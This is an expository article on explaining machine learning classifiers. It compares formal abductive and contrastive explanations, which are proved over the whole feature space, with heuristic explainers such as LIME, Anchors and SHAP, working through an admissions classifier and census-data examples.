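# Rigorous and heuristic explanations of machine learning models: must an explanation hold on every possible input?

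## Classifiers, feature spaces and what an explanation claims

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to account for the outputs of trained machine learning models. When a bank's model refuses a loan, for example, someone may want to know what about the applicant led to the refusal. A common kind of answer picks out a few facts about the input, such as the applicant's income and age, and presents them as enough to produce the output. Read literally, this answer implies that the model would also refuse anyone else with the same income and age.

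Researchers have built two families of tools to produce these answers. Heuristic explainers run the model on altered copies of the input and use the results to estimate which facts matter. The best known are LIME (2016), SHAP (2017) and Anchors (2018). Rigorous explainers, which date from 2018 and 2019, translate the model into logical or arithmetical constraints and prove that the chosen facts are enough to guarantee the prediction. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva reserved the word "rigorous" for explanations that hold "over the entire instance space". The two camps mainly disagree about whether an explanation should meet that standard, and the answer depends a good deal on what that space contains.

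### Classifiers and instances

A classifier is a function that assigns to every input one label from a finite list of classes. The features are the attributes that describe an input, and each feature has a domain, the set of values it can take. An instance, in the sense used here, is the particular input whose prediction someone wants explained. It is written v, and the classifier's prediction for it is κ(v). (Some papers use "instance" for any input at all, or for an input together with its prediction.)

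Most of what follows uses one small example. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) describes a university admissions classifier with four yes/no features: whether the applicant has work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam, and has the grade point average (GPA) the university expects. The classifier starts from a 30% probability of admission, adjusts it separately for each feature, and admits the applicant if the result is at least 50%. Four yes/no features allow only 16 possible applicants, so the paper could list them all. The classifier admits six. An applicant with four yeses gets a probability of 99.7%, one with only the work experience and the GPA gets 90.6%, and one with only the GPA gets 4.3%.

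### The feature space and its size

The feature space, F, is the set of all combinations of feature values. With m features whose domains are D₁ to Dₘ,

F = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₘ,

and if the domains are finite, the number of points in F is the product of their sizes. The definition is standard, and *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) still builds on it in the same form. For the admissions classifier the product is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16.

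A feature space grows quickly as features are added. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) includes a six-row extract from a well-known set of census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The extract has six features: education (four values), marital status (three), occupation (four), relationship (four), sex (two) and weekly hours (three). The feature space for those six rows has 4 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 combinations. The full data set, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), has 48,842 rows and 14 features. Its eight categorical features give 30,858,240 combinations, more than 600 for every row, even without age, hours worked and the other numerical features.

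Images have far larger feature spaces. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, holds 70,000 greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, so each picture has 784 features. *Training Experimentally Robust and Interpretable Binarized Regression Models Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2021) reduced each pixel to 1 if its brightness was above half the maximum and to 0 otherwise. F still contains 2⁷⁸⁴ images, or roughly 10²³⁶, and nearly all of them look like static. If features are real numbers, F is infinite unless the analyst first divides each feature's range into intervals, as *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) required.

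Nothing in the definition asks whether a combination could occur. The product for the census extract includes this record:

(Masters, Never-Married, Sales, Husband, Male, ≤ 40 hours)

A record of a husband who has never married is contradictory, but it is still a point of F, and the classifier makes a prediction for it. Of the 1,152 combinations, 384 (a third) contain this kind of contradiction, pairing "Husband" or "Wife" with a marital status other than "Married".

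### Selecting features and scoring them

Explanations of a prediction come in two main forms, which *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) calls feature selection and feature attribution. Feature selection identifies a set of features whose values are meant to be enough for the prediction. Anchors and most of the rigorous tools produce explanations of this form. Feature attribution, which LIME and SHAP use, gives every feature a number for how much it counted for or against the prediction.

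The admissions classifier shows the difference because it computes a sum. It starts at −0.85 on the log-odds scale (the natural logarithm of the odds of admission) and adds one number for each feature. For the applicant with four yeses, it adds 2.26 for work experience, 2.18 for the GPA, 1.25 for being a first-time applicant and 0.98 for the exam, and it admits because the total is above zero. Those four numbers are a good scoring explanation, with work experience ranked first and the GPA just behind it.

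The scores alone do not show which features were enough for admission. That also depends on the numbers the classifier would have added for a "no", which are −0.98 for a repeat applicant and −0.35 for a failed exam. Even with both of these added, the total is still 2.26, so work experience and the GPA were enough. The first application, the exam and the GPA were also enough together, since an applicant with just those three gets a probability of 0.61. Work experience, the feature with the highest score, was therefore not strictly needed. Both forms of explanation are correct here, but they answer different questions, and a reader who takes a list of scores for a list of sufficient conditions will sometimes be wrong.

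The two forms also differ in how clearly they show where they apply. *Nothing Else Matters (2016)*, a paper from the heuristic side, pointed out that the reach of a linear explanation such as LIME's is not explicit, "which may lead to human error". A rule at least has conditions and applies only to inputs that meet them.

Both forms are local explanations, meaning that they concern one prediction. Global explanations describe the whole model. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, describe the usual global approach as finding a simpler, readable model that mimics the original. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give a more exact version, the global sufficient reason, which is a set of features whose values determine the prediction for every input. For the admissions classifier, that set contains all four features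 because each one affects some applicant's result, so the explanation is accurate but not very informative. The disagreement between rigorous and heuristic explainers is mostly about local explanations, particularly those that select features.

### Which inputs does the claim cover?

"These values were enough" is a claim about other inputs, and it stays incomplete until someone states which ones. Call that set U, the domain of the claim. A set of features S is then a sufficient set for the instance v if

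for every x in U: if xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

In words, every input in U that agrees with the instance on the features in S gets the same prediction. Papers often leave U unstated because they use the same choice throughout. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) is unusual in requiring a request for an explanation to specify U along with the classifier and the instance.

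There are four main answers in the literature.

The first reading takes U to be all of F, so inputs that describe never-married husbands count as much as any others. The admissions paper did this, as did *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018), which extended logic-based explanation to neural networks.

Another option is to consider only the inputs that could occur. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, use domain constraints, which are rules about which feature values can occur together. They use these rules to exclude impossible inputs before checking whether the chosen feature values are enough to guarantee the prediction.

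U can also be much smaller, either a sample of inputs or a neighbourhood of the instance. Amgoud and her co-authors give an example with two binary features and a classifier that outputs 1 when exactly one feature is 1. The instance is (0, 0), with prediction 0, and the only other input in the sample is (0, 1), with prediction 1. On that sample, "the second feature was 0" is enough to explain the prediction. It is no longer enough if the sample also includes (1, 0), which has prediction 1. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) uses neighbourhoods, letting the remaining features vary only within a fixed distance of their original values. It also describes a minimal variant that replaces the remaining features with one fixed baseline, such as the mask token of a language model, and checks the single input that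 results.

The last answer replaces "every" with a probability threshold. It uses a probability distribution over inputs and requires that, among inputs that match the instance on S, the prediction stay the same with probability at least δ, for instance 0.95. Setting δ = 1 restores the absolute claim, provided that the distribution gives every input in F a nonzero probability.

These choices can change whether an explanation holds. One example is the claim "the GPA was enough" for the earlier applicant with four yeses. The second row below uses a rule invented for illustration, that the programme accepts applications only from people with work experience. The other figures follow from the published classifier.

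| Inputs covered | Inputs with the GPA | Of these, admitted | "The GPA was enough" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 combinations | 8 | 5 | False |
| Possible inputs only, if work experience is compulsory | 4 | 4 | True |
| Inputs that differ from the applicant's in at most one feature | 4 | 4 | True |
| All 16, each equally likely | 8 | 5 | Holds with probability 0.63 |
| All 16, as frequent as the classifier's own probabilities imply | 8 | 5 | Holds with probability 0.79 |

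The model, the applicant and the explanation are the same in every row. The last two rows differ only in how common each kind of applicant is, which changes the figure by 16 percentage points. People who disagree about whether an explanation is correct may therefore be disagreeing about U, and further testing of the model will not resolve that.

### What an automated reasoner does

Anyone can check a claim about all of F by reading down a table when F contains 16 applicants, but not when it contains 2⁷⁸⁴ images. For spaces that large, rigorous explainers rely on automated reasoners, which are programs that decide whether anything satisfies all of a given set of conditions. SAT solvers handle conditions on true/false variables, SMT solvers add arithmetic and other theories, and mixed-integer linear programming solvers handle linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers.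 Verifiers built for neural networks do the same job.

To test whether a set of features is sufficient, the explainer gives the reasoner constraints that describe the model, fix the chosen features at the instance's values, and require a different prediction. Any solution is a counterexample, an input that matches the explanation but gets another label. If the reasoner proves that no solution exists, the explanation holds for every input.

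Marques-Silva and Ignatiev illustrate this with a neural network small enough to follow by hand. It has two binary inputs and predicts 1 when max(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, 0) is above zero. The encoding replaces the maximum by two non-negative variables, t and s, at least one of which must be zero:

x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 = t − s

The prediction is 1 exactly when t is positive. For the instance (1, 0), whose prediction is 1, x₁ = 1 guarantees that prediction whatever the value of x₂. A counterexample would need t = 0, and so 0.5 + x₂ = −s, which is impossible because the left side is at least 0.5 and the right side is at most zero. Fixing only x₂ = 0 does not guarantee the prediction. Setting x₁ = 0 with t = 0 gives −0.5 = −s, which s = 0.5 satisfies, so the input (0, 0) is a counterexample.

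The first of those arguments ruled out both values of x₂ together, without trying each in turn. In the same way, a reasoner can sometimes settle a question about 10²³⁶ images without checking them individually. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes the usual way to turn such checks into an explanation. The program starts with the complete instance and drops one feature at a time, restoring any feature whose removal allows a counterexample. The remaining features form an abductive explanation, a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed.

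A reasoner's proof covers every input its constraints allow. If the constraints describe only the model and the feature domains, U is all of F. Adding the condition that every husband is married removes inputs describing never-married husbands from U, and the same reasoner can then run the same check on the remaining inputs.

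## The case for explanations that hold on every input

Most rigorous explainers produce proofs that cover all of F. The researchers behind them argue that an explanation that fails anywhere in F is unsound, and that nobody should rely on unsound explanations where a wrong decision could do serious harm.

### Two routes to the same definition

Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, traces the field to two teams that worked independently. Adnan Darwiche's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, came to explanations by studying Boolean functions. Shih and colleagues converted a Bayesian network classifier into a decision diagram, a graph that gives the same yes/no answers as the classifier, and then searched it for prime implicants. An implicant is a set of feature values that forces a particular output, and it is prime if no smaller subset of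 those values also forces that output. They called the prime implicants that match a given input its PI-explanations.

The other team, Ignatiev and colleagues (2019), started from abduction, which is reasoning from an observed result back to hypotheses that would entail it. In their paper, the model is the background theory, the prediction is the observed result, and the instance's feature values are the candidate hypotheses. An explanation is a minimal set of those values that, given the model, entails the prediction. They pointed out that a decision diagram can be exponentially large and that the earlier method worked only for Bayesian networks. Their own method needs the model expressed as constraints and a reasoner that can decide whether one statement follows from another. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) treats the two views as equivalent but prefers abduction because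 it also accommodates non-Boolean classifiers and regression models.

Both routes lead to the same definition. A set of features X is an abductive explanation of κ(v) if it is sufficient over all of F, so that κ(x) = κ(v) for every x in F that agrees with v on X, and if no proper subset of X is sufficient. The second condition excludes unnecessary features. Without it, the full set of features would always qualify, because only v itself agrees with v on every feature. An abductive explanation is minimal in the sense that no feature can be removed, but it need not be the shortest one. The university applicant with four yeses has three abductive explanations: work experience and the GPA; work experience, a first application and the exam; and a first application, the exam and the GPA. The last two are longer than the first, but if any feature were removed from either, the classifier would reject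 some applicant who matches the remaining features.

Minimality matters even for models that people tend to consider self-explanatory. Marques-Silva's 2022 survey gives the example of a decision tree for tic-tac-toe boards, where the path for one board tests five squares. An x in the top right and an x in the bottom right are enough to force the prediction, whatever the other three squares contain. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that, in experiments on trees from state-of-the-art learners, often more than 80% of the paths contained unnecessary conditions.

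### The argument for covering every input

Taken literally, the explanation "age and income were enough for the refusal" means that the model refuses every applicant with that age and income. One approved such applicant refutes it, however many others were refused. A heuristic explainer that samples altered inputs may find this counterexample. If it does not, the explanation is still unproved unless the sample included every matching input.

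An explanation that only lists two features as enough for a prediction gives the reader no information about its assumptions. People usually use "enough" more loosely in conversation, but they can normally state their assumptions if asked. For example, someone who says a match was enough to start a fire assumes there was oxygen in the room.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give a fictional example in which two friends, Bessie and Clive, apply for loans at the same bank. The bank's AI turns Clive down, and the reason it gives is that he is between 30 and 45 and earns between $50,000 and $70,000. Bessie is baffled, because the bank approved her loan and gave her the same reasons. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite experiments in which comparable cases occurred with a frequency of up to 99.7% for some data sets and models.

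Bessie and Clive match on age and income, so these facts cannot explain why the bank approved her and refused him. Marques-Silva's survey calls such explanations "useless in practice". Even if the two explanations are read as probabilistic, at most one can be correct, because the model cannot refuse most applicants in that age and income bracket and also approve most of them. Abductive explanations rule out this conflict. If Clive's age and income were sufficient for his refusal, the model would refuse everyone who matched him on both, including Bessie.

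The remaining premise is that people who use models in high-stakes settings do not know in advance which inputs the models will receive. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev observe that model-agnostic explainers, which treat the model as a black box, have to analyse training data to learn how inputs are distributed. Once a model is in use, that data may be unavailable, or it may be unrepresentative, either from the start or because the population has changed. A proof over F does not depend on a distribution, so it remains valid when the population changes, as long as the model stays the same. A set that is sufficient over F is also sufficient over every smaller collection of inputs, so a user can rely on it without knowing which collection is the right one. From these premises, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that formal methods are the only viable way to compute explanations in high-risk situations.

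### Holding at every point, and every point mattering

The first two premises are not enough to establish the conclusion. They show that an explanation should have no exceptions among the inputs it covers, but not which inputs it should cover. Because Bessie and Clive are both customers of the bank, their case would refute the bank's explanation even if U contained only people who had actually applied for a loan. It gives no reason to require that the explanation also hold for a husband who has never married. Only the third premise supports extending the requirement to all of F, and it does so by assuming that any combination of feature values might occur.

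The demand that an explanation be meaningful over the entire feature space F can mean two things. One is that the explanation holds at every point of F, which is a mathematical property that a reasoner can prove or refute. The other is that every point of F is an input worth considering, which is a judgement about the setting in which people use the model, and no analysis of the model can settle it.

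The case for requiring an explanation to hold on every point of F depends on the judgement that all of those points can occur. If some cannot, a counterexample among them affects nobody, but an explainer that counts it has to add a feature to the explanation to exclude it. Suppose again that the admissions programme accepts applications only from people with work experience. "The GPA was enough" is then true of everyone who can apply. An explainer that covers all of F will still reject that explanation, because the classifier turns down some imaginary applicants who have the GPA but no experience. It may return "work experience and the GPA" instead, which is correct but includes a condition that every applicant meets.

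The example also shows an advantage of F. An explanation that is sufficient on F is sufficient on any smaller set of inputs, though it may no longer be minimal there. An explainer that covers too many inputs can therefore include unnecessary features, but its explanations will still hold on every input that can occur. One that covers too few can tell Clive something false. Covering all of F is a reasonable precaution for someone who is unsure which inputs can occur and would be badly hurt by a false claim. That does not make a shorter explanation defective if it is correct on every input that can occur. The precaution becomes harder to justify as the share of impossible points grows. Such points make up at least a third of the small census example and almost all of the space of digit images.

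Proponents have acknowledged the problem. In 2022, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev listed it among their field's open challenges, writing that formal explanations "assume that any point in feature space is possible" and that this is sometimes untrue. In a survey the same year, Marques-Silva also noted that some inputs may be impossible, and described early work on adding constraints to the definition. In his 2024 survey, however, he still gives every point in feature space the same probability whenever he calculates an average.

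### Finding an explanation by deletion

The usual way to compute an abductive explanation is the deletion algorithm, which drops one feature at a time and restores any that turn out to be needed. Each query to the reasoner lets one more feature vary along with those already dropped.

The small neural network from the previous section, which computes x₁ OR x₂, illustrates the algorithm. Its encoding was x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 = t − s, with t and s non-negative. For the instance (1, 0), the algorithm makes two queries. Each query searches for an input with prediction 0, which means setting t = 0.

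| Feature to drop | Value still fixed | Equation with t = 0 | Answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂ = 0 | x₁ − 0.5 = −s | Solved by x₁ = 0, s = 0.5 | Keep x₁ |
| x₂ | x₁ = 1 | 0.5 + x₂ = −s | No solution | Drop x₂ |

The algorithm returns {x₁}, meaning that the network predicts 1 because the first input is 1. Trying x₂ first would have given the same result, since this instance has only one abductive explanation. The order matters at (1, 1), where either input alone is enough to guarantee the prediction, so the algorithm drops whichever one it tries first and returns the other.

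The algorithm never has to recheck a feature it has decided to keep, because sufficiency is monotonic. Adding a feature to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, since fewer inputs match the larger set and all of them already had the right prediction. Conversely, if a set is not sufficient, none of its subsets is either. The algorithm keeps a feature when it finds a counterexample, an input that matches the other fixed features but gets a different prediction. Later deletions only allow more inputs to match, so the counterexample remains valid. One pass, with one query for each feature, therefore guarantees a minimal result.

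Without monotonicity, a single deletion pass can keep more features than it needs. Suppose a set of features only had to preserve the prediction for 60% of matching applicants, with all 16 combinations counted equally. Take the applicant who has work experience and the GPA, has applied before and failed the exam. The GPA alone meets this standard, since the classifier admits five of the eight applicants who have it. If the explanation also includes the previous application and the failed exam, only two applicants match and the classifier admits one of them, which is below 60%. A deletion pass that tries to remove work experience first, then the GPA, then the other two features, keeps both work experience and the GPA, although either would have been enough alone.

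The procedure predates its use on machine learning models. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev trace it to work from 1991 on locating the source of a contradiction in a set of linear constraints. They add that Leslie Valiant used the same general algorithm in 1984, and that some authors find it implicit in John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* of 1843. Newer alternatives such as QuickXplain differ mainly in the number of queries they make, which in the worst case still grows in proportion to the number of features.

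### Contrastive explanations and the hitting-set duality

Clive might be less interested in why the bank refused him than in why it did not approve him. In *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, Ignatiev and colleagues gave this second question a definition of its own. A set of features Y is a contrastive explanation if

there is an x in F such that xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v),

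and if no proper subset of Y has this property. In words, letting the features in Y vary while everything else stays the same makes a different prediction possible, and no smaller part of Y would do.

For the applicant with four yeses, no single change leads to a rejection. Five pairs of changes do:

- work experience and the first application
- work experience and the exam
- work experience and the GPA
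- the first application and the GPA
- the exam and the GPA

Each of the applicant's three abductive explanations shares at least one feature with every pair on this list, and would no longer do so if any of its features were removed. Such a set is called a minimal hitting set. The 2020 paper proved that the abductive explanations of any prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. The result adapts Raymond Reiter's 1987 theorem about diagnosing faults in systems.

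To prove this, suppose that X shares no feature with some contrastive explanation Y. Then fixing X leaves all of Y free to vary, which is enough to change the prediction, so X is not sufficient. Conversely, if X is not sufficient, some input agrees with the instance on X but gets a different prediction. The features on which that input differs from the instance all lie outside X and include a contrastive explanation, so X shares no feature with that explanation. The sufficient sets are therefore the sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and the minimal ones are the abductive explanations. Exchanging the roles of the two kinds of explanation proves the other direction.

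The duality can be used to check whether a list of explanations is complete. This would have helped in the 2020 paper, which takes a decision tree from a textbook that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. The tree predicts "skip" for long items, "read" for short items that start a new thread, and, for short follow-ups, "read" only if the user knows the author. For a short item by a known author in a new thread, the paper gives "short and new" as the only explanation. If that were right, each of the two features would be a contrastive explanation by itself, so changing the item to a follow-up would be enough to change the prediction to "skip". But the tree still predicts "read" for a short follow-up by a known author, because "short and by a known author" is also an explanation.

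The duality can also be used to list every explanation of a prediction, which deletion cannot do because it stops at one. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev consider it crucial to be able to find out whether any explanation of a bank's decision to decline a loan includes a feature such as gender. A single explanation without gender would not settle this, because another explanation may include it.

The 2019 paper's algorithm for finding shortest explanations also uses hitting sets. It keeps a list of feature sets that the explanation must hit, and proposes the smallest set that hits them all. If the reasoner finds a counterexample, the algorithm adds the set of features on which the counterexample differs from the instance to the list. The first proposal with no counterexample is a shortest explanation. For the applicant with four yeses, this is work experience and the GPA. The number of queries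 can grow exponentially in the worst case.

### Adversarial examples and guaranteed changes

An adversarial example is an altered input, close to the original, that the model classifies differently. Contrastive explanations are defined in almost the same way, and *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives the exact correspondence, measuring distance by the number of features that change. If a contrastive explanation has k features, there is an adversarial example at distance k. Conversely, the features that change in an adversarial example are enough to alter the prediction, so they include a contrastive explanation. The size of the smallest contrastive explanation is therefore the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, which is two for the applicant with four yeses.

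This measure doesn't account for the size of each change. Changing an applicant's age from 25 to 80 counts as one change, and so does changing it from 25 to 26. But much of the concern about adversarial examples is about changes too small for a person to notice. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) addresses this by considering only inputs within a chosen distance of the instance. The duality still holds under this restriction, and an abductive explanation becomes an irreducible reason why the model has no adversarial example within that distance. A deletion query is then a search for an adversarial example with some of the features held fixed.

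A contrastive explanation shows that a different prediction is possible, but it does not guarantee one. If Clive's explanation is "income", some income would have led to an approval, but he is not told which. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, define a stronger kind, the conjunctive counterfactual explanation. It specifies which features to change, their new values, and any features that must stay the same, and it guarantees a different prediction for every input that meets these conditions. Their example is a classifier that predicts 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or if x₃ is 1. For the input (1, 0, 0), it predicts 0, and the contrastive explanations are {x₂} and {x₃}. Changing x₃ to 1 guarantees a prediction of 1 for any values of the other features. Changing x₂ to 1 guarantees it only if x₁ stays at 1, so the counterfactual explanation for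 x₂ must also include x₁.

The method for computing these explanations combines existing tools. It finds a contrastive explanation, takes the altered input that the reasoner produced as its witness, and computes an abductive explanation for that input. On tree ensembles and neural networks, the method was efficient in practice and generally required no more feature changes than popular counterfactual explainers that return only a single altered input.

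### Confidence and exact values

An abductive explanation guarantees the predicted class but not the model's confidence in it. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* illustrates this with two iris flowers that have the same petal length and width. A hypothetical model classifies both as *Iris setosa*, but assigns the other species a probability of 2% for the first flower and 49% for the second. The explanation "these petal measurements were enough" is correct for both flowers, even though the model is almost undecided about the second.

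The paper proposes reporting a minimum confidence threshold, which is the model's lowest confidence on any input that matches the explanation. In the admissions example, this threshold distinguishes explanations that otherwise look equally good. Among all applicants who match "work experience and the GPA", the lowest probability of admission is 91%, compared with 99.7% for the applicant with four yeses. The lowest probability is 61% for "first application, exam and GPA" and 56% for "work experience, first application and exam".

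A user can also set the threshold in advance and ask for an explanation that meets it. If the threshold is 95%, none of the three explanations qualifies, but adding the exam to work experience and the GPA raises the minimum to 97%. No explanation can meet a threshold above the model's confidence in the instance itself, since the instance always matches its own explanation. The deletion algorithm still works, because adding a feature can raise the minimum but never lower it, except that each query now returns the lowest confidence among matching inputs instead of a yes or no. In experiments on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, ordinary abductive explanations often guaranteed much less confidence than the model had in the instance. The confidence-aware versions consistently guaranteed more and were only modestly longer.

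The other gap is that an abductive explanation fixes its features at exact values. If a model judges a patient who is 1.82 metres tall and weighs 90 kilograms to be at risk, the explanation "height and weight were enough" is guaranteed only for people of exactly that height and weight, and doesn't cover someone who is 1.81 metres tall. When features are measured on a continuous scale, a proof can therefore cover infinitely many inputs and still apply to hardly anyone else.

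*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2024) widens the values that an abductive explanation allows. An inflated explanation gives each feature a set or interval of values, and the prediction stays the same for every combination of them. The algorithm starts from an abductive explanation and extends one feature at a time for as long as the reasoner can still prove that this holds. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier labels drivers as accident risks from their age group and car colour. For a young adult with a red car, the abductive explanation is "young adult and red". The inflated version is "young adult or senior, and red, blue, green or black", which shows that only adults in the middle age group and drivers of silver or white cars avoid the label.

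In the other main example, a student's final mark is the larger of a weighted sum (30% quiz, 60% exam, 10% homework) and the mark for an optional project. A final mark of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project gets a final mark of 8, which is a B. "Quiz 5 and project 8" is an abductive explanation because the project mark keeps the final mark at 8 or above, and with 5 on the quiz the weighted sum can't exceed 8.5, even with perfect exam and homework marks. The inflated explanation widens this to a quiz mark of at most 6.6 and a project mark between 7 and 8.8. The exact upper limits are just below 6.67 and 9, but the algorithm approaches them only to a precision the user chooses.

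A prediction can have several inflated explanations, so someone still has to choose which to show. The order in which the algorithm extends the features can change the result, and there may be many abductive explanations to start from. When Shih and colleagues analysed a classifier that predicts a US congressman's party from 16 votes, they found 30 PI-explanations for a single Republican, the shortest of which listed nine votes. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, look for the inflated explanation that covers as much of F as possible, arguing that the most widely applicable explanation is the most likely to seem sensible to a person. In their example, a classifier predicts a high risk of disease for anyone aged at least 60 who weighs at least 80 kilograms, and the patient is 65 and weighs 85. Ages run from 20 to 80 and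 weights from 50 to 150, so the most general explanation is "aged 60 to 80 and weighing 80 to 150 kilograms", which is exactly the classifier's rule.

Choosing the explanation with the widest coverage again raises the question of which points of F matter. Coverage in that example is the fraction of each feature's range that the explanation includes. Extending the explanation to include weights from 140 to 150 kilograms therefore counts as much as extending it to include weights from 80 to 90, although far more patients weigh between 80 and 90 kilograms.

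## The case for fast approximate explainers

Heuristic explainers are not designed to cover F, and their results depend on which altered copies of the instance they test. Each explainer draws its copies from a probability distribution, called its perturbation distribution, and its explanations are estimates about that distribution. Defenders of these tools argue that such an estimate is often all people need.

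### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near the instance being explained. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method. LIME first represents the instance as a list of 1s and 0s that a person can interpret. Each 1 stands for a word that is present in a text, or for a superpixel (a patch of similar neighbouring pixels) in an image. LIME then switches randomly chosen 1s to 0s, which deletes those words or greys out those patches, and records the complicated model's output for each altered copy. Finally, it fits a linear model to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the instance.

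The explanation is the linear model g that minimises

L(f, g, πᵥ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πᵥ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² and πᵥ(z) = exp(−D(v, z)² / σ²).

Here f(z) is the probability the model assigns to the class being explained for an altered copy z, and z′ is that copy's list of ones and zeros. D is a distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as copies get further from the instance. Ω(g) penalises complexity, in practice by limiting the explanation to K features. LIME chooses these features with Lasso, a form of regression that sets small weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

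In the admissions example, the applicant has four yeses, and each altered copy changes some of them to "no". There are only 16 versions, so LIME can use each of them once instead of sampling. If D is ordinary straight-line distance, the formula can be set so that each changed answer halves a copy's weight. With this setting and K = 2, the fitted model gives the GPA a weight of 0.55 and work experience a weight of 0.52, so losing the GPA lowers the estimated probability of admission by 55 percentage points.

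This linear model estimates the applicant's probability of admission at 95%, close to the classifier's 99.7%. For an applicant who differs only in lacking work experience, it estimates 43%, but the classifier gives 61% and admits. It makes the same kind of mistake for an applicant who lacks only the GPA. Letting the linear model use all four features corrects both decisions, but the model then gives the original applicant a 105% chance of admission.

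### Anchors

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) replaced LIME's weights with an if-then rule, to make the explanation's reach explicit. For a rule A and a perturbation distribution D, they define two quantities:

precision(A) = the probability that κ(z) = κ(v), for z drawn from D among inputs that satisfy A

coverage(A) = the probability that z satisfies A, for z drawn from D

An anchor is a rule that the instance satisfies and whose precision is at least a threshold τ. Computing precision exactly is infeasible for most models, so the method estimates it from samples and requires P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ. It looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those that pass. The paper sets τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05.

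The search begins with the empty rule, which every input satisfies, and adds one condition at a time. To estimate a candidate rule's precision, it draws inputs that satisfy the rule and counts how often the model's prediction stays the same. To avoid wasting queries on poor candidates, the paper uses KL-LUCB, an algorithm for multi-armed bandit problems, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. At each step, the algorithm draws one new sample for the rule with the highest estimated precision and one for whichever other rule has the highest upper confidence limit. It stops when the first rule's lower limit exceeds the second's upper limit, within a small tolerance. The search then keeps sampling the best rule until its confidence interval lies entirely above or below τ. It carries forward the ten best rules at each stage, because it couldn't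 undo an early mistake if it followed only one.

Suppose all 16 combinations are equally likely. For the applicant with four yeses, the best single conditions are GPA and work experience, each with a precision of 0.63. Together they reach a precision of 1.0 and cover a quarter of the combinations. This anchor is the same as the shortest abductive explanation, but Anchors only estimates the rule's precision, so it cannot certify that the rule has no exceptions.

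The perturbation distribution depends on the type of data. For tables, Anchors keeps the values named in the rule and copies the rest from a single real record. The copied values occur together in real data, but they can clash with the fixed ones. If the rule fixes "Husband" and the copied row belongs to someone who has never married, the result is one of the contradictory census records described earlier. For text, Anchors replaces the other words with similar words of the same part of speech. For images, it covers the remaining superpixels with part of another picture.

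### SHAP

SHAP instead aims to divide a prediction among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, credit each feature with the change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over the orders in which the features could be revealed. Exact calculation is usually too slow, so their general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, samples sets of known features, estimates the expected output for each set, and fits a weighted linear regression to these estimates. There is a separate dispute over whether the scores rank features sensibly.

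### What the methods promise

None of these papers offers an explanation guaranteed to hold on all of F. LIME is designed for local fidelity, meaning agreement with the model near the instance, which Ribeiro and colleagues state "does not imply global fidelity". They also warn that there may be no faithful linear model if the original is highly non-linear even close to the instance, and suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. SHAP's guarantee of "local accuracy" means only that the scores add up to the model's output for the instance itself.

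Anchors comes closest to claiming sufficiency. The 2018 paper calls its rules "sufficient" conditions, in quotation marks, and says that changes to the other features "do not matter", but its formal definition requires only high precision under D. On three tabular data sets with three models each, the anchors' average precision on unseen records ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, against a target of 95%.

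An anchor that leaves ten yes/no features free matches 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs. If these are equally likely, the anchor meets the 95% precision target if at least 973 of them get the same prediction as the instance being explained. It can therefore have up to 51 counterexamples, while an abductive explanation can have none.

The limit of 51 counterexamples depends on the uniform distribution. If 95% of the probability falls on 100 of the inputs, the other 924 could all be counterexamples and the anchor would still reach its threshold. This matters little to someone who expects to see only the common 100, but the assurance is much weaker than "95%" suggests if the population is expected to change.

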